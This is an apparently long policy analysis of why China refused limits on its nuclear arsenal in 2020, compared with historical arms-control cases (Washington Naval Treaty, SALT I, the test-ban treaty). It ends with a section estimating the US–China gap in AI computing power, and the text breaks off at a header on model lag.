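China's stockpile has grown faster than the Pentagon forecast in its 2020 report on the Chinese military, which expected it to at least double over the next decade. Zhao's lecture slides, *Chinese Nuclear Policy* (2024), list the Pentagon's estimates: about 200 weapons for decades, a figure in the low 200s in 2020, and 500 in 2023. By those estimates, the stockpile doubled in three years. SIPRI's estimates start higher, rising from 320 warheads in January 2020 to 620 in January 2026, which is not quite double in six years. Part of the alarm about the speed of the build-up therefore comes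 from a low starting estimate.

The Pentagon projected that China would have 700 warheads in 2027, 1,000 in 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. SIPRI's figures imply that China has added about 50 a year on average. At that pace it would reach 1,000 in about 2033. To get there in 2030, it would now have to add 75 to 95 a year. If China is waiting to finish its build-up before it negotiates, the wait could be longer than the Pentagon's dates suggest.

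The timing fits a planned build-up better than any other explanation in the table. It doesn't establish why China planned one.

### Insecurity, status or both

One common answer is that China was protecting its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Suppose, using invented inputs, that one Chinese warhead in ten survives a first strike and American interceptors can then stop 30. Two warheads would have reached the United States in 2020, and 32 would in 2026. A government that relies on retaliation might therefore see a doubled arsenal as much more than twice as good.

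Silos also use up an attacker's weapons. The United States would need 640 of the roughly 1,370 warheads it has on long-range missiles to aim two at each of the 320 new silos, even though most of the silos seem to be empty.

Zhao doubts that these technical worries were the main driver, for four reasons. First, American forces had improved gradually and fairly openly, and China had not expanded its arsenal much after far bigger shocks, such as Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for space-based missile defences or the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. Second, silos were a poor answer to interceptors. Manoeuvring missiles, decoys, or launches from directions that American radars cover badly would have been more cost-effective, and Russia, which had the same worry, had developed new kinds of delivery system instead. Third, shortly before the discovery, senior Chinese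 experts, some of them military, had been arguing that the deterrent was still largely credible, and Zhao says many still do not understand the military rationale. Fourth, if American weapons had been the cause, Beijing would have had every reason to say so and press Washington.

The last of these is the weakest. Fu did publicly cite American missile defences and planned missile deployments as his reason for keeping China's numbers vague, and a government that wants vague numbers has good reason not to explain its silos. Zhao concedes that silos may be particularly useful against a disarming first strike, and that New START's limits probably influenced Russia's choice. His point about the experts is harder to answer, though it rests partly on private conversations that others can't check. It suggests that China's top leaders made the decision without the people who had explained Chinese nuclear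 policy to the world for decades.

Zhao's own explanation is political. Xi expected relations with the United States to get worse and ordered a larger force. When they deteriorated, he saw an existential threat and accelerated the build-up. He also lifted earlier leaders' limits on the military's nuclear modernisation. Chinese leaders have always valued the bomb partly for the standing it brings. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without it China would not have counted as a major power, and Xi in 2016 called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of great-power status. On Zhao's account, Xi also expects a stronger arsenal to make the United States accept China's political system and coexist with it.

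In *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Zhao argues that Beijing thinks a stronger deterrent will stabilise relations by forcing American officials to treat China as a peer. If so, a cap on the arsenal would limit what Beijing expects to improve relations, which makes arms control unattractive for reasons that have little to do with fairness. The essay reports that in March 2026 China announced that it would "strengthen and enlarge" its strategic deterrence capabilities.

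China's official description of its arsenal has changed less than the arsenal itself. In April 2026 Guo said that China kept its nuclear capabilities at the "minimum level", according to CGTN's *China's nuclear policy injects stability, certainty to the world, says FM spokesperson* (2026). Chinese officials described a much smaller arsenal in the same way in 2019 and 2020. Either China now sets the minimum much higher, or the term no longer limits the size of its arsenal.

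American critics put less weight on Beijing's fear. Cronin and Tsujihiro, in *Trump-Xi Summit's Nuclear Shadow over Asia*, published by the Hudson Institute, interpret Xi's manner at his May 2026 Beijing summit with Trump as a sign that he believes time is on China's side. They add that China's build-up is straining extended deterrence, the American promise to protect allies with its nuclear forces. Zhao thinks Xi is both insecure and ambitious, so the two readings overlap. Both imply that China had little reason to accept a numerical limit in 2020, but they differ on what could change its mind. On Zhao's reading, political reassurance from Washington might help, while a government that is simply confident of winning the race would not need it.

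### What China discloses and what it hides

Fu's case for secrecy went beyond his remark about blurring. He told *Kommersant* that there are two kinds of nuclear transparency, one about policy and intention and one about capacity and quantity. He thought publishing numbers did little for trust, and argued that a country with about 6,000 warheads and a policy of possible first use only widens its deterrence by announcing its totals. He called China's pledge of no first use transparency "in the most meaningful sense".

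China has stuck closely to that distinction. ECFR reports that China's 2025 white paper on arms control acknowledged an interest in reducing nuclear risks, but proposed to do so by having all five permanent members of the Security Council adopt no first use. Critics call the idea unenforceable, since no inspector can verify an intention, and possibly counterproductive. China also gave the United States and other countries advance notice of two missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. It already has an agreement with Russia requiring such notices, but has rebuffed calls to sign any new ones. Notice of a launch lowers the risk that someone will mistake a test for an attack, without revealing how many other missiles China has.

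Requests for numbers or access have been much less successful. When American and Chinese officials met in November 2023, the Americans pushed for more transparency about China's forces and made little progress. CNN reported in October 2026 that China had proposed exchanging visits between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied it three days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Somebody may have floated the idea informally before Beijing decided against it, but nobody has confirmed a Chinese offer of access.

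The prediction that secrecy would ease as the force grew has failed so far, possibly because of the silos. Satellites can count 320 silos in the desert but can't easily see which ones hold missiles, so China has less need to hide where its missiles are and more need to hide which silos are loaded. Inspectors who opened the lids would reveal which ones are loaded. The same secrecy is also convenient for a government that wants to expand its arsenal without argument, and outsiders couldn't tell the two motives apart.

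Chinese scholars still take the threat to survivability more seriously than Zhao does. In 2024 Li Bin and Wu Riqiang published a paper on the American strategy of damage limitation, which seeks the ability to destroy or intercept enough of an enemy's weapons to blunt its retaliation. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's summary in *The Real Motives for China's Nuclear Expansion*, they concluded that China and the United States should use nuclear dialogue to stabilise their competition. Neither they nor Zhao defends China's refusal to talk. Zhao wrote in *View From Beijing* (2020) that American missile defence would remain the "strongest external driver" of China's modernisation if Washington left the concern unaddressed. He suggested a joint study of how to build a system that could stop North Korean missiles but not Chinese ones. His later work, written after the appearance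 of silo fields that few experts had expected, gives more weight to causes inside China.

### Medium-range missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in a 1987 treaty that China never joined. China built a large force of these missiles while the treaty barred the other two from doing so. If protecting this advantage was China's main reason for refusing talks, it should have shown interest in a deal that left those missiles out.

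China has had few chances to show whether it would accept limits on intercontinental weapons alone. Trump's order of April 2019 asked for an agreement on "all the missiles", and no government has since offered China a treaty confined to intercontinental weapons. The explanation that China refused in order to protect its shorter-range missiles is therefore hard to refute, but there is also little evidence for it. Fu and his colleagues objected just as firmly to talks about warheads, where those missiles were not the issue.

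The advantage has also shrunk. Zhao (2020), in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, notes that Russia had complained since the mid-2000s about limits on its missiles that did not apply to China, and that China's decision to stay out contributed to the treaty's collapse in 2019. The United States is now free to place such missiles near China, and in 2020 Fu listed that threat among his reasons for secrecy. If China had cared mainly about this class of weapon, it would have had good reason by then to offer a trade. Its official proposals instead centre on no first use, which would not remove any missiles on either side.

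### Talks that followed the politics

In 2020 Fu suspected that Washington wanted to use China as an excuse for leaving New START. The Biden administration removed the basis for that suspicion in February 2021 by extending the treaty, but China still did not join negotiations. That November, Joe Biden and Xi discussed nuclear issues in a video summit. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said they had agreed to "look to begin to carry forward discussion on strategic stability". The officials' meeting did not take place until November 2023.

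In 2024 China suspended the consultations, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, which have nothing directly to do with nuclear weapons. Zhao thinks this choice of grievance was typical. American experts use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side can gain by striking first or by racing to build weapons. Chinese leaders, he says, use it for the overall relationship, including American respect for their political system and for what they call China's core interests. He heard an increasingly clear message from Chinese officials that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they discussed nuclear weapons.

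The events of 2026 fit that message fairly well. New START expired in February, and Fu's old suspicion began to look better founded. Zhao explains in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States let the treaty go because it did not want restrictions that excluded China. Trump had also turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Also in February, Washington accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and Beijing called the charge "entirely groundless" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*). If distrust explained China's refusal, China should have stopped talking altogether.

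Instead, contacts increased. Trump went to Beijing in May, and he and Xi used the phrase "constructive strategic stability". By September American officials were telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the administration had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and the alleged test. In the week of 5 October diplomats from the five recognised nuclear powers met in New York for one of their occasional discussions of doctrine. A few days later Sun Xiaobo, Fu's successor as head of arms control, accused the United States of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) quotes him as blaming American nuclear-sharing arrangements and extended deterrence.

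The state of relations therefore seems to determine when China will talk, but has much less effect on what it will accept. China does distrust American motives. Zhao wrote in 2020 that China had long suspected strong states of using arms control to extract concessions from weak ones, and he thought that Billingslea's threat to spend China into oblivion had reinforced the suspicion. But Beijing has voiced this suspicion whether relations were good or bad, both to an administration that kept New START and to one that dropped it.

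### Shenzhen, November 2026

Xi, Putin and Trump met for 80 minutes on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, in the first such meeting between leaders of the three countries. In a joint "declaration toward peace" they agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They set no limits on arsenals and agreed no steps towards any, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

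Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association was unimpressed. He noted that in January 2022 the same three countries, together with Britain and France, had made the same statement about nuclear war and also expressed a wish for progress on disarmament, which the Shenzhen text lacks. The five had been discussing nuclear risks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. According to an analysis in *Responsible Statecraft*, which Lebanon24 (2026) summarises in Arabic, the one real novelty was that China agreed to discuss nuclear risks in a dedicated three-way format, after years of refusing arms control negotiations with the other two. The declaration gave no date or agenda.

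Xi wanted more contact but not more limits. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, he proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism, but the leaders left the mechanism out of the declaration. The United States and Russia already have round-the-clock centres for this purpose, and ECFR suggests that China set up its own. Such measures suit China because they reduce the risk of war without anyone counting warheads. The meeting also gave China the standing that Zhao says its leaders want from their arsenal, since Xi hosted the leaders of the two larger nuclear powers and described the three countries as the main victors of the Second World War.

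In remarks that Xinhua released beforehand, Xi called for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. This omission was the most discussed sign of change, and it could signal a softer position. It could equally reflect Xi's courtesy as host, or the fact that a dialogue about risks involves no limits and so needs no conditions. Mao had repeated China's refusal only a month before, and Kang reports that the condition still applies.

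Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had said they would stop building if he reduced American weapons by 2,000. No Chinese source has confirmed this, and the Foreign Ministry quickly contradicted a similar claim he made in May 2019.

If the offer was genuine, it would be a large change from 2020, when Fu demanded a cut that today would remove 83 per cent of the usable American stockpile. A cut of 2,000 would remove 54 per cent, leaving 1,700 American warheads against 620 Chinese ones, or about 2.7 to 1. That is better for China than the 3.7 to 1 it can expect in 2030 without a deal. But if the 1,342 retired American warheads counted towards the 2,000, Washington would give up only 658 usable warheads, the ratio would be about 4.9 to 1, and China would do better to keep building.

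Kimball wrote in December's *Arms Control Today* that there were still no negotiations with China or Russia, either separately or together. He urged the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and to add no warheads to those they already have. If China could still fill its empty silos under such a freeze, its loaded launchers and bombers could rise from about 350 to 567. Otherwise, the freeze would stop the build-up with about two-thirds of the new silos still empty.

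### A refusal of numbers

China has refused requests from two American presidents to accept any cap on its nuclear force or any procedure for counting it, but it supports some other limits. It says that it observes a moratorium on nuclear testing, it wants its rivals bound by a treaty, and it would like all five nuclear-weapon states to commit to not using nuclear weapons first. China's planned build-up best explains why it refused a cap, because it accounts for both the speed of the expansion and China's unchanged answer after the gap between the arsenals halved. Secrecy best explains why even talks about transparency made no progress. China's argument that the arsenals were too unequal was accurate in 2020 and useful to it, but it is doubtful as a reason for the refusal, because China still makes the same argument when the gap is much smaller.

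That leaves open whether better terms would have worked. The best evidence that they might have is the phrase "at this stage" and Trump's account of the 2,000 weapons, but each is weak on its own. Zhao's essay concludes that China seems to have no interest in constraining its capabilities, though that could be true now and change by the 2030s. Zhao himself argued in 2020 that China's interests would align with arms control over time, and that even a symbolic endorsement by Xi, which Shenzhen may turn out to have been, would help start a debate inside China.

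Washington could test whether China objects only to unfair terms without cutting 2,000 warheads. It could propose the pledge Lewis suggests, to stay under 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The pledge would leave China room to fill every silo it has dug and would need no inspectors, so if unfair terms were its only objection, China would have little reason to refuse. If it refused anyway, the most likely reasons would be that it plans to go past 700 or does not want any numerical limit.

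## Weaker powers that refused or accepted earlier limits

Weaker powers sometimes sign limits that keep them weaker. China did so in 1996, when it signed a ban on nuclear tests after carrying out about 45, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. Its refusal of three-way talks was therefore not inevitable, and earlier cases give some idea of which terms affect whether a weaker power signs.

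The Soviet Union refused the first offer of nuclear limits. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States promised to destroy its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs and knew how to make them. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. It feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly and declined to endorse it in December 1946. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

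### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

In 1921 Japan had the world's third-largest navy, behind those of Britain and the United States. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington that November by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan also made cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3.

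Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. Its naval planners estimated that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, too small for a successful attack by that estimate, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough. The difference was only 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Hughes had little reason to give way, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan's delegates could settle for 60.

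Instead of the 70 per cent it had asked for, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to add fortifications or naval bases in most of their western Pacific possessions, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan made the same promise about its outlying islands, but not its home islands. An American fleet without a strong base west of Hawaii would have struggled to fight near Japan, so the clause dealt with much of the danger that had prompted Japan's request.

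Japan also expected to fall further behind if it refused a fixed ratio. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, did not think Japan could win a shipbuilding race against American industry. A fixed ratio is attractive to a trailing power in that position.

That judgement did not last in Tokyo. Katō Kanji, a naval adviser on the same delegation, opposed the ratio and became the leader of the navy's "Fleet Faction", which wanted parity with the Americans in the western Pacific. The 1930 London treaty allowed Japan close to 70 per cent of the American tonnage in cruisers and other smaller ships, but did not satisfy the faction. By 1934 Japan was demanding an equal ceiling for all three navies, which Britain and the United States refused. That December, Japan gave the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The compensation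 was still in force when Japan gave it up, but the officers who then set naval policy valued it less than the freedom to build.

### SALT I and the choice of what to count

When the superpowers first discussed a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964, the United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more. The interim agreement they signed that May, as part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze missile launchers for five years. It allowed the United States 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers, or 1,710 in total, and the Soviet Union 1,618 and 740, or 2,358 in total. Either country could add submarine launchers, up to a further limit, if it retired older launchers.

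The United States led on other measures. It had about three times as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union and more than twice as many strategic warheads, and in 1970 it had begun fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The agreement limited neither bombers nor multiple warheads, so the Soviet Union could catch up on both while the measure on which it led was frozen. It tested its own multiple warheads in 1973 and deployed them within a few years.

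Moscow also got the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed on the same day, which limited each side to two small missile-defence sites. This protected the Soviet ability to retaliate against a country with better technology. The United States stopped a rapid Soviet build-up of missile silos at a time when it was building none.

The United States complained most loudly about inequality. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty leave the country with lower limits than the Soviet Union, and SALT II, signed in 1979, set equal limits. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never ratified the treaty. The missile-defence treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

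Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making agreement possible in 1972, after negotiations had failed in 1964. But the Soviet Union had also closed the gap in launchers between those years, and it is impossible to tell from these two negotiations alone which change mattered more.

### What the test ban froze

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest counter-example to China's refusal in 2020, because China accepted a limit alongside the same rivals while it was far behind them. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) gives the usual count of 45 Chinese tests between 1964 and 1996. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the physicist Hui Zhang reconstructs 46 in his history of the programme.

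A test ban would leave China with much less data than the United States, which was also planning a $4 billion programme of laboratory research and simulation to maintain its warheads without explosions. Rebecca Johnson, a disarmament campaigner who reported on the negotiations from Geneva, thinks the five nuclear powers understood this. In *Unfinished Business* (2009), she writes that it was "undoubtedly useful" to the United States that the ban would probably freeze the differences among them. The other four seemed willing to accept this, she adds, perhaps because they recognised that money largely determined the differences anyway.

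China bargained over how much the test ban would favour the more advanced powers. The other four nuclear powers each wanted to keep very small explosions legal. By Johnson's account, the United States wanted a limit equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of conventional explosive, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. China refused to discuss numbers and proposed banning any weapon test that released nuclear energy, because it worried that loopholes would help states with better technology keep improving their weapons. But it also wanted an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and negotiators understood that it would favour a threshold of around 500 tons if there had to be one.

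In August 1995 President Bill Clinton announced his support for a nuclear test ban that allowed no yield. The Acronym Institute, the disarmament group Johnson co-founded, judged that this left Beijing "no public option but to embrace the decision", despite some internal problems, because it had been arguing for the same thing.

### Why China signed

China used the negotiations to finish testing. In October 1993 it had promised to help conclude a test ban treaty "no later than 1996", and during the talks its diplomats repeated the date to signal that they also meant no earlier. Meanwhile it carried out about two tests a year. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999), it wanted smaller and more powerful warheads before the ban ended underground testing. Lighter warheads let a missile fly further or carry several at once. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996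 and announced a moratorium the same day, hours before the Geneva talks resumed (Poole, *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*, 1996).

The tests seem to have achieved a good deal. According to the publisher's account of Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Chinese sources show that China could make smaller, lighter warheads than some analysts had suggested. When China signed, a sceptical commentator in The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) assumed that it must have seen a technical breakthrough coming.

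China also faced diplomatic pressure. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely, in a package that called for a test ban by 1996 and "utmost restraint" on testing until then. Four days later China tested a bomb of 85 to 110 kilotons. It had planned the test for early May, and Johnson reports a claim that diplomats from the other nuclear powers persuaded it to wait until the conference was over. The test and France's decision a month later to resume its own testing angered many governments without nuclear weapons. But by then the nuclear powers had their permanent treaty, and Iran's ambassador argued that the desire for it had restrained testing more than any moratorium. This makes the treaty's extension a weak explanation for China's signing of the test ban sixteen months later.

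The risk of isolation probably counted for more in China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to stop testing. Sha Zukang, its chief negotiator, later wrote that the United States had "exerted great pressure upon China", in an article reposted by The BRICS Post. Japan had also suspended some of its aid. On 10 September 1996 the UN General Assembly approved the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Refusal would have put China alongside India, Bhutan and Libya, which voted against it. China signed on 24 September, immediately after the United States.

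The fullest Chinese explanation for accepting the test ban comes from Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army who served on the negotiating team and wrote a 1998 report for Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). As summarised in CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, she argued that China put economic development first and needed peace to pursue it, wanted to move with the world trend, and already had "an effective nuclear force for self-defense". An officer defending her government's decision would naturally stress its good intentions, so her last reason is more informative. It suggests that the army could accept the ban because it thought its existing warheads were good enough.

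India faced the same test-ban treaty in the same year as China, but had tested only once, in 1974. The ban would have stopped it from proving its warhead designs, and Johnson writes that the five nuclear powers wanted the treaty partly to cap India's and Pakistan's abilities before either had built much of an arsenal. India refused to sign, and tested again in 1998. Its position also differed from China's because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state and excluded India from that status. India was also in an election period in which nuclear policy was contentious.

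### A promise that is not yet law

China gave up less by signing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty than the text suggests. The treaty allows on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve. China had asked for a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, according to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian institute. But inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which requires 44 named states to ratify it. China had insisted that the 44 include every state able to test, so India's refusal was enough to block the treaty. China has therefore accepted the ban for thirty years without having to admit an inspector under it.

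China has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, and The Independent reported Sha's complaint that the Americans were signing treaties they would not ratify. He also said that China would not test before its own legislature had approved the treaty. In *China*, a chapter of a 2022 report on nuclear materials, Zhang writes that Beijing is most likely waiting for Washington to ratify first.

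The United States now says China has broken the promise. On 6 February 2026 DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out explosive tests and prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he dated one test to 22 June 2020, the day the Vienna talks opened without China. He said the Chinese army had hidden its explosions by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal.

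The public evidence is inconclusive. A second American official put the event at magnitude 2.75, and the VCDNP (2026), a Vienna disarmament institute, identifies the station he relied on as Makanchi in Kazakhstan. The test-ban organisation's own network recorded two tiny events twelve seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said they were far below the roughly 500 tons that the network can reliably detect, and that the data could not establish their cause. The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, noted that month that no other government had confirmed the charge.

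The allegation is at least physically possible. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling in rock, where China held its earlier tests, could cut the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The US appears to find such tests hard to detect, since on 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of testing China is accused of.

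China denies the charge. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited an early statement by Floyd that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Floyd's later and fuller statement does not support so firm a denial. A ministry spokesman called the charge a pretext for American testing, and the timing gives him some support, since Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with others. If the charge is true, China is a poor example of a weaker power accepting a limit. Tests of 100 tons to a kiloton can help improve warhead designs, so they would be most valuable to a country that had stopped after 45 tests and found that it needed more.

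### What separates acceptance from refusal

The four cases contain six decisions, if India's refusal of the test ban and Japan's withdrawal count separately. China's 2020 refusal makes seven.

| Decision | What the trailing power got | Did it think it had enough? | What the limit covered | Cost of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union refused, 1946 | A promise of later American disarmament | No | All weapons and production | Low |
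| Japan accepted, 1922 | No new American or British bases nearby | Its navy was divided | Warship tonnage | A building race it expected to lose |
| Japan withdrew, 1934 | The same, plus a better ratio in smaller ships | No | Warship tonnage | Its navy thought it bearable |
| Soviet Union accepted, 1972 | Limits on missile defence, freedom to add warheads | Yes, in launchers | Missile launchers | A race in missile defence |
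| China accepted, 1996 | Time for its last tests | Apparently | Testing | Isolation alongside India |
| India refused, 1996 | Nothing it valued | No | Testing | Isolation, which it accepted |
| China refused, 2020 | No offer | Probably not | Warheads | Low |

Compensation helps persuade a weaker power to accept limits, but it has to address what that power fears. The Washington Naval Treaty's clause on Pacific bases did this for Japan, although Japan later left the treaty. Limits on missile defence did it for the Soviet Union. In 2020 China's diplomats complained about American missile defences, but the United States offered no limits on them.

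Sufficiency fits the decisions best, but partly because it is hard to observe. Outsiders infer from China's signature in 1996 that it had enough test data, which makes the explanation somewhat circular. Sufficiency also depends on who is judging, as the two Katōs show.

A ban on testing is a conduct rule, which limits what a country does rather than how much it has. Limits on AI could take either form. Conduct rules appeal to the trailing side because everyone gives up the same activity and nobody signs a document that ranks the parties. The test ban also left China free to make any number of warheads of the types it had already tested, so its later build-up did not in itself breach the treaty. India's refusal shows that a conduct rule is not enough by itself, because a ban on an activity still hurts a country that has not yet done enough of it.

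India faced much more diplomatic pressure when it refused the test ban in 1996 than China did when it refused three-way talks in 2020. Although 158 governments supported the test ban, India still refused it. The demand for three-way talks came mainly from Washington, while Russia said that China should decide for itself, and Britain and France were also outside the US-Russian treaty.

These cases don't establish a rule, because they are famous ones chosen to bear on China, and they leave out offers that governments turned down quietly or never made because they expected a refusal. With only seven decisions, four explanations can also fit almost any pattern. Comparing one country with itself at different times is a little safer, since more stays the same. Japan accepted naval limits in 1922, when it expected to lose a race, and withdrew in 1934, when its navy no longer feared one. China signed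 the test ban when it was poorer and put economic growth ahead of military spending, but by 2020 it could afford to compete. Zhao argues that China's small arsenal in earlier decades reflected a gap that it could not hope to close, and quotes Mao's remark that there was no point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures".

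## The US–China compute gap and what different AI limits would do to it

Weaker powers have accepted limits more readily when they expected to fall further behind without them. It is hard to tell what China should expect in AI, because estimates of the American lead differ widely. They range from about 7 to 1 up to 50 to 1 in computing power (compute), and from rough parity to eight months in AI models. The compute estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they count chips at different points between the factory and the user.

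### Chips made, owned and rented

The highest ratio compares what each country's companies produce. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire estimated, without giving a method, that in 2026 China would produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on US–China AI policy in Biden's National Security Council and on arms control with Russia in Trump's first administration. He wrote before the Beijing summit of May 2026 to argue for tighter export controls on chips. A low figure for Chinese output helps his case, because it suggests that China could not replace the American chips it lost.

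In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could build 1.5 million chips in 2026 with the memory available to it from Chinese factories, stockpiles and smugglers. Those chips would provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents of compute. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would provide 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in compute.

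The two figures are close once other American suppliers are counted. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. If Nvidia also accounts for about 60 per cent of 2026 output, American designers will ship about 38 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's output will be 2.3 per cent of theirs. Including smaller Chinese designers would raise that percentage slightly.

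Chinese companies own more compute than China's factories could have supplied, because they have bought many chips from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had over 70 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

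Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number from two incomplete records: allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains, and press reports on the dealers who sell them inside China. After simulating how much of the trade goes undetected, Epoch put the median at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's. Including it raises China's share of world compute from just over 5 per cent to about 8.

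Another Epoch AI estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and Chinese production data to track where chips ended up. By that estimate, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

Chinese companies can also use chips in third countries. American rules stop Nvidia from selling them its best chips but allow them to rent the same chips in foreign data centres. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, renting is their largest source of American compute. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway, and most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

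These Epoch estimates all exclude rented chips from China's share. About 18 per cent of the world's compute is outside the US and China. If Chinese companies rented a quarter of that compute, a figure chosen only for illustration, China's share would rise to about 14.5 per cent, and the American lead would fall to 5 to 1.

Two other estimates try to cover total compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much as China, while Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the ratio at about nine. Both argue that the United States has room to slow AI down, which is easier to argue if its lead is large.

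| What the estimate counts | American lead | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI compute produced in 2026 | about 50 to 1 | McGuire |
| Nvidia's 2026 output against Huawei's | 26 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Total AI compute | 16 to 1 | 80,000 Hours |
| Compute that companies owned at the end of 2025 | about 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Total AI compute | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Compute located in each country, since 2022 | about 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |

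The lower ratios matter more than the top two for a limit on AI. Production shows how China would fare if it lost access to foreign chips, while the chips its companies own or rent determine what they can train now.

### How far the models lag

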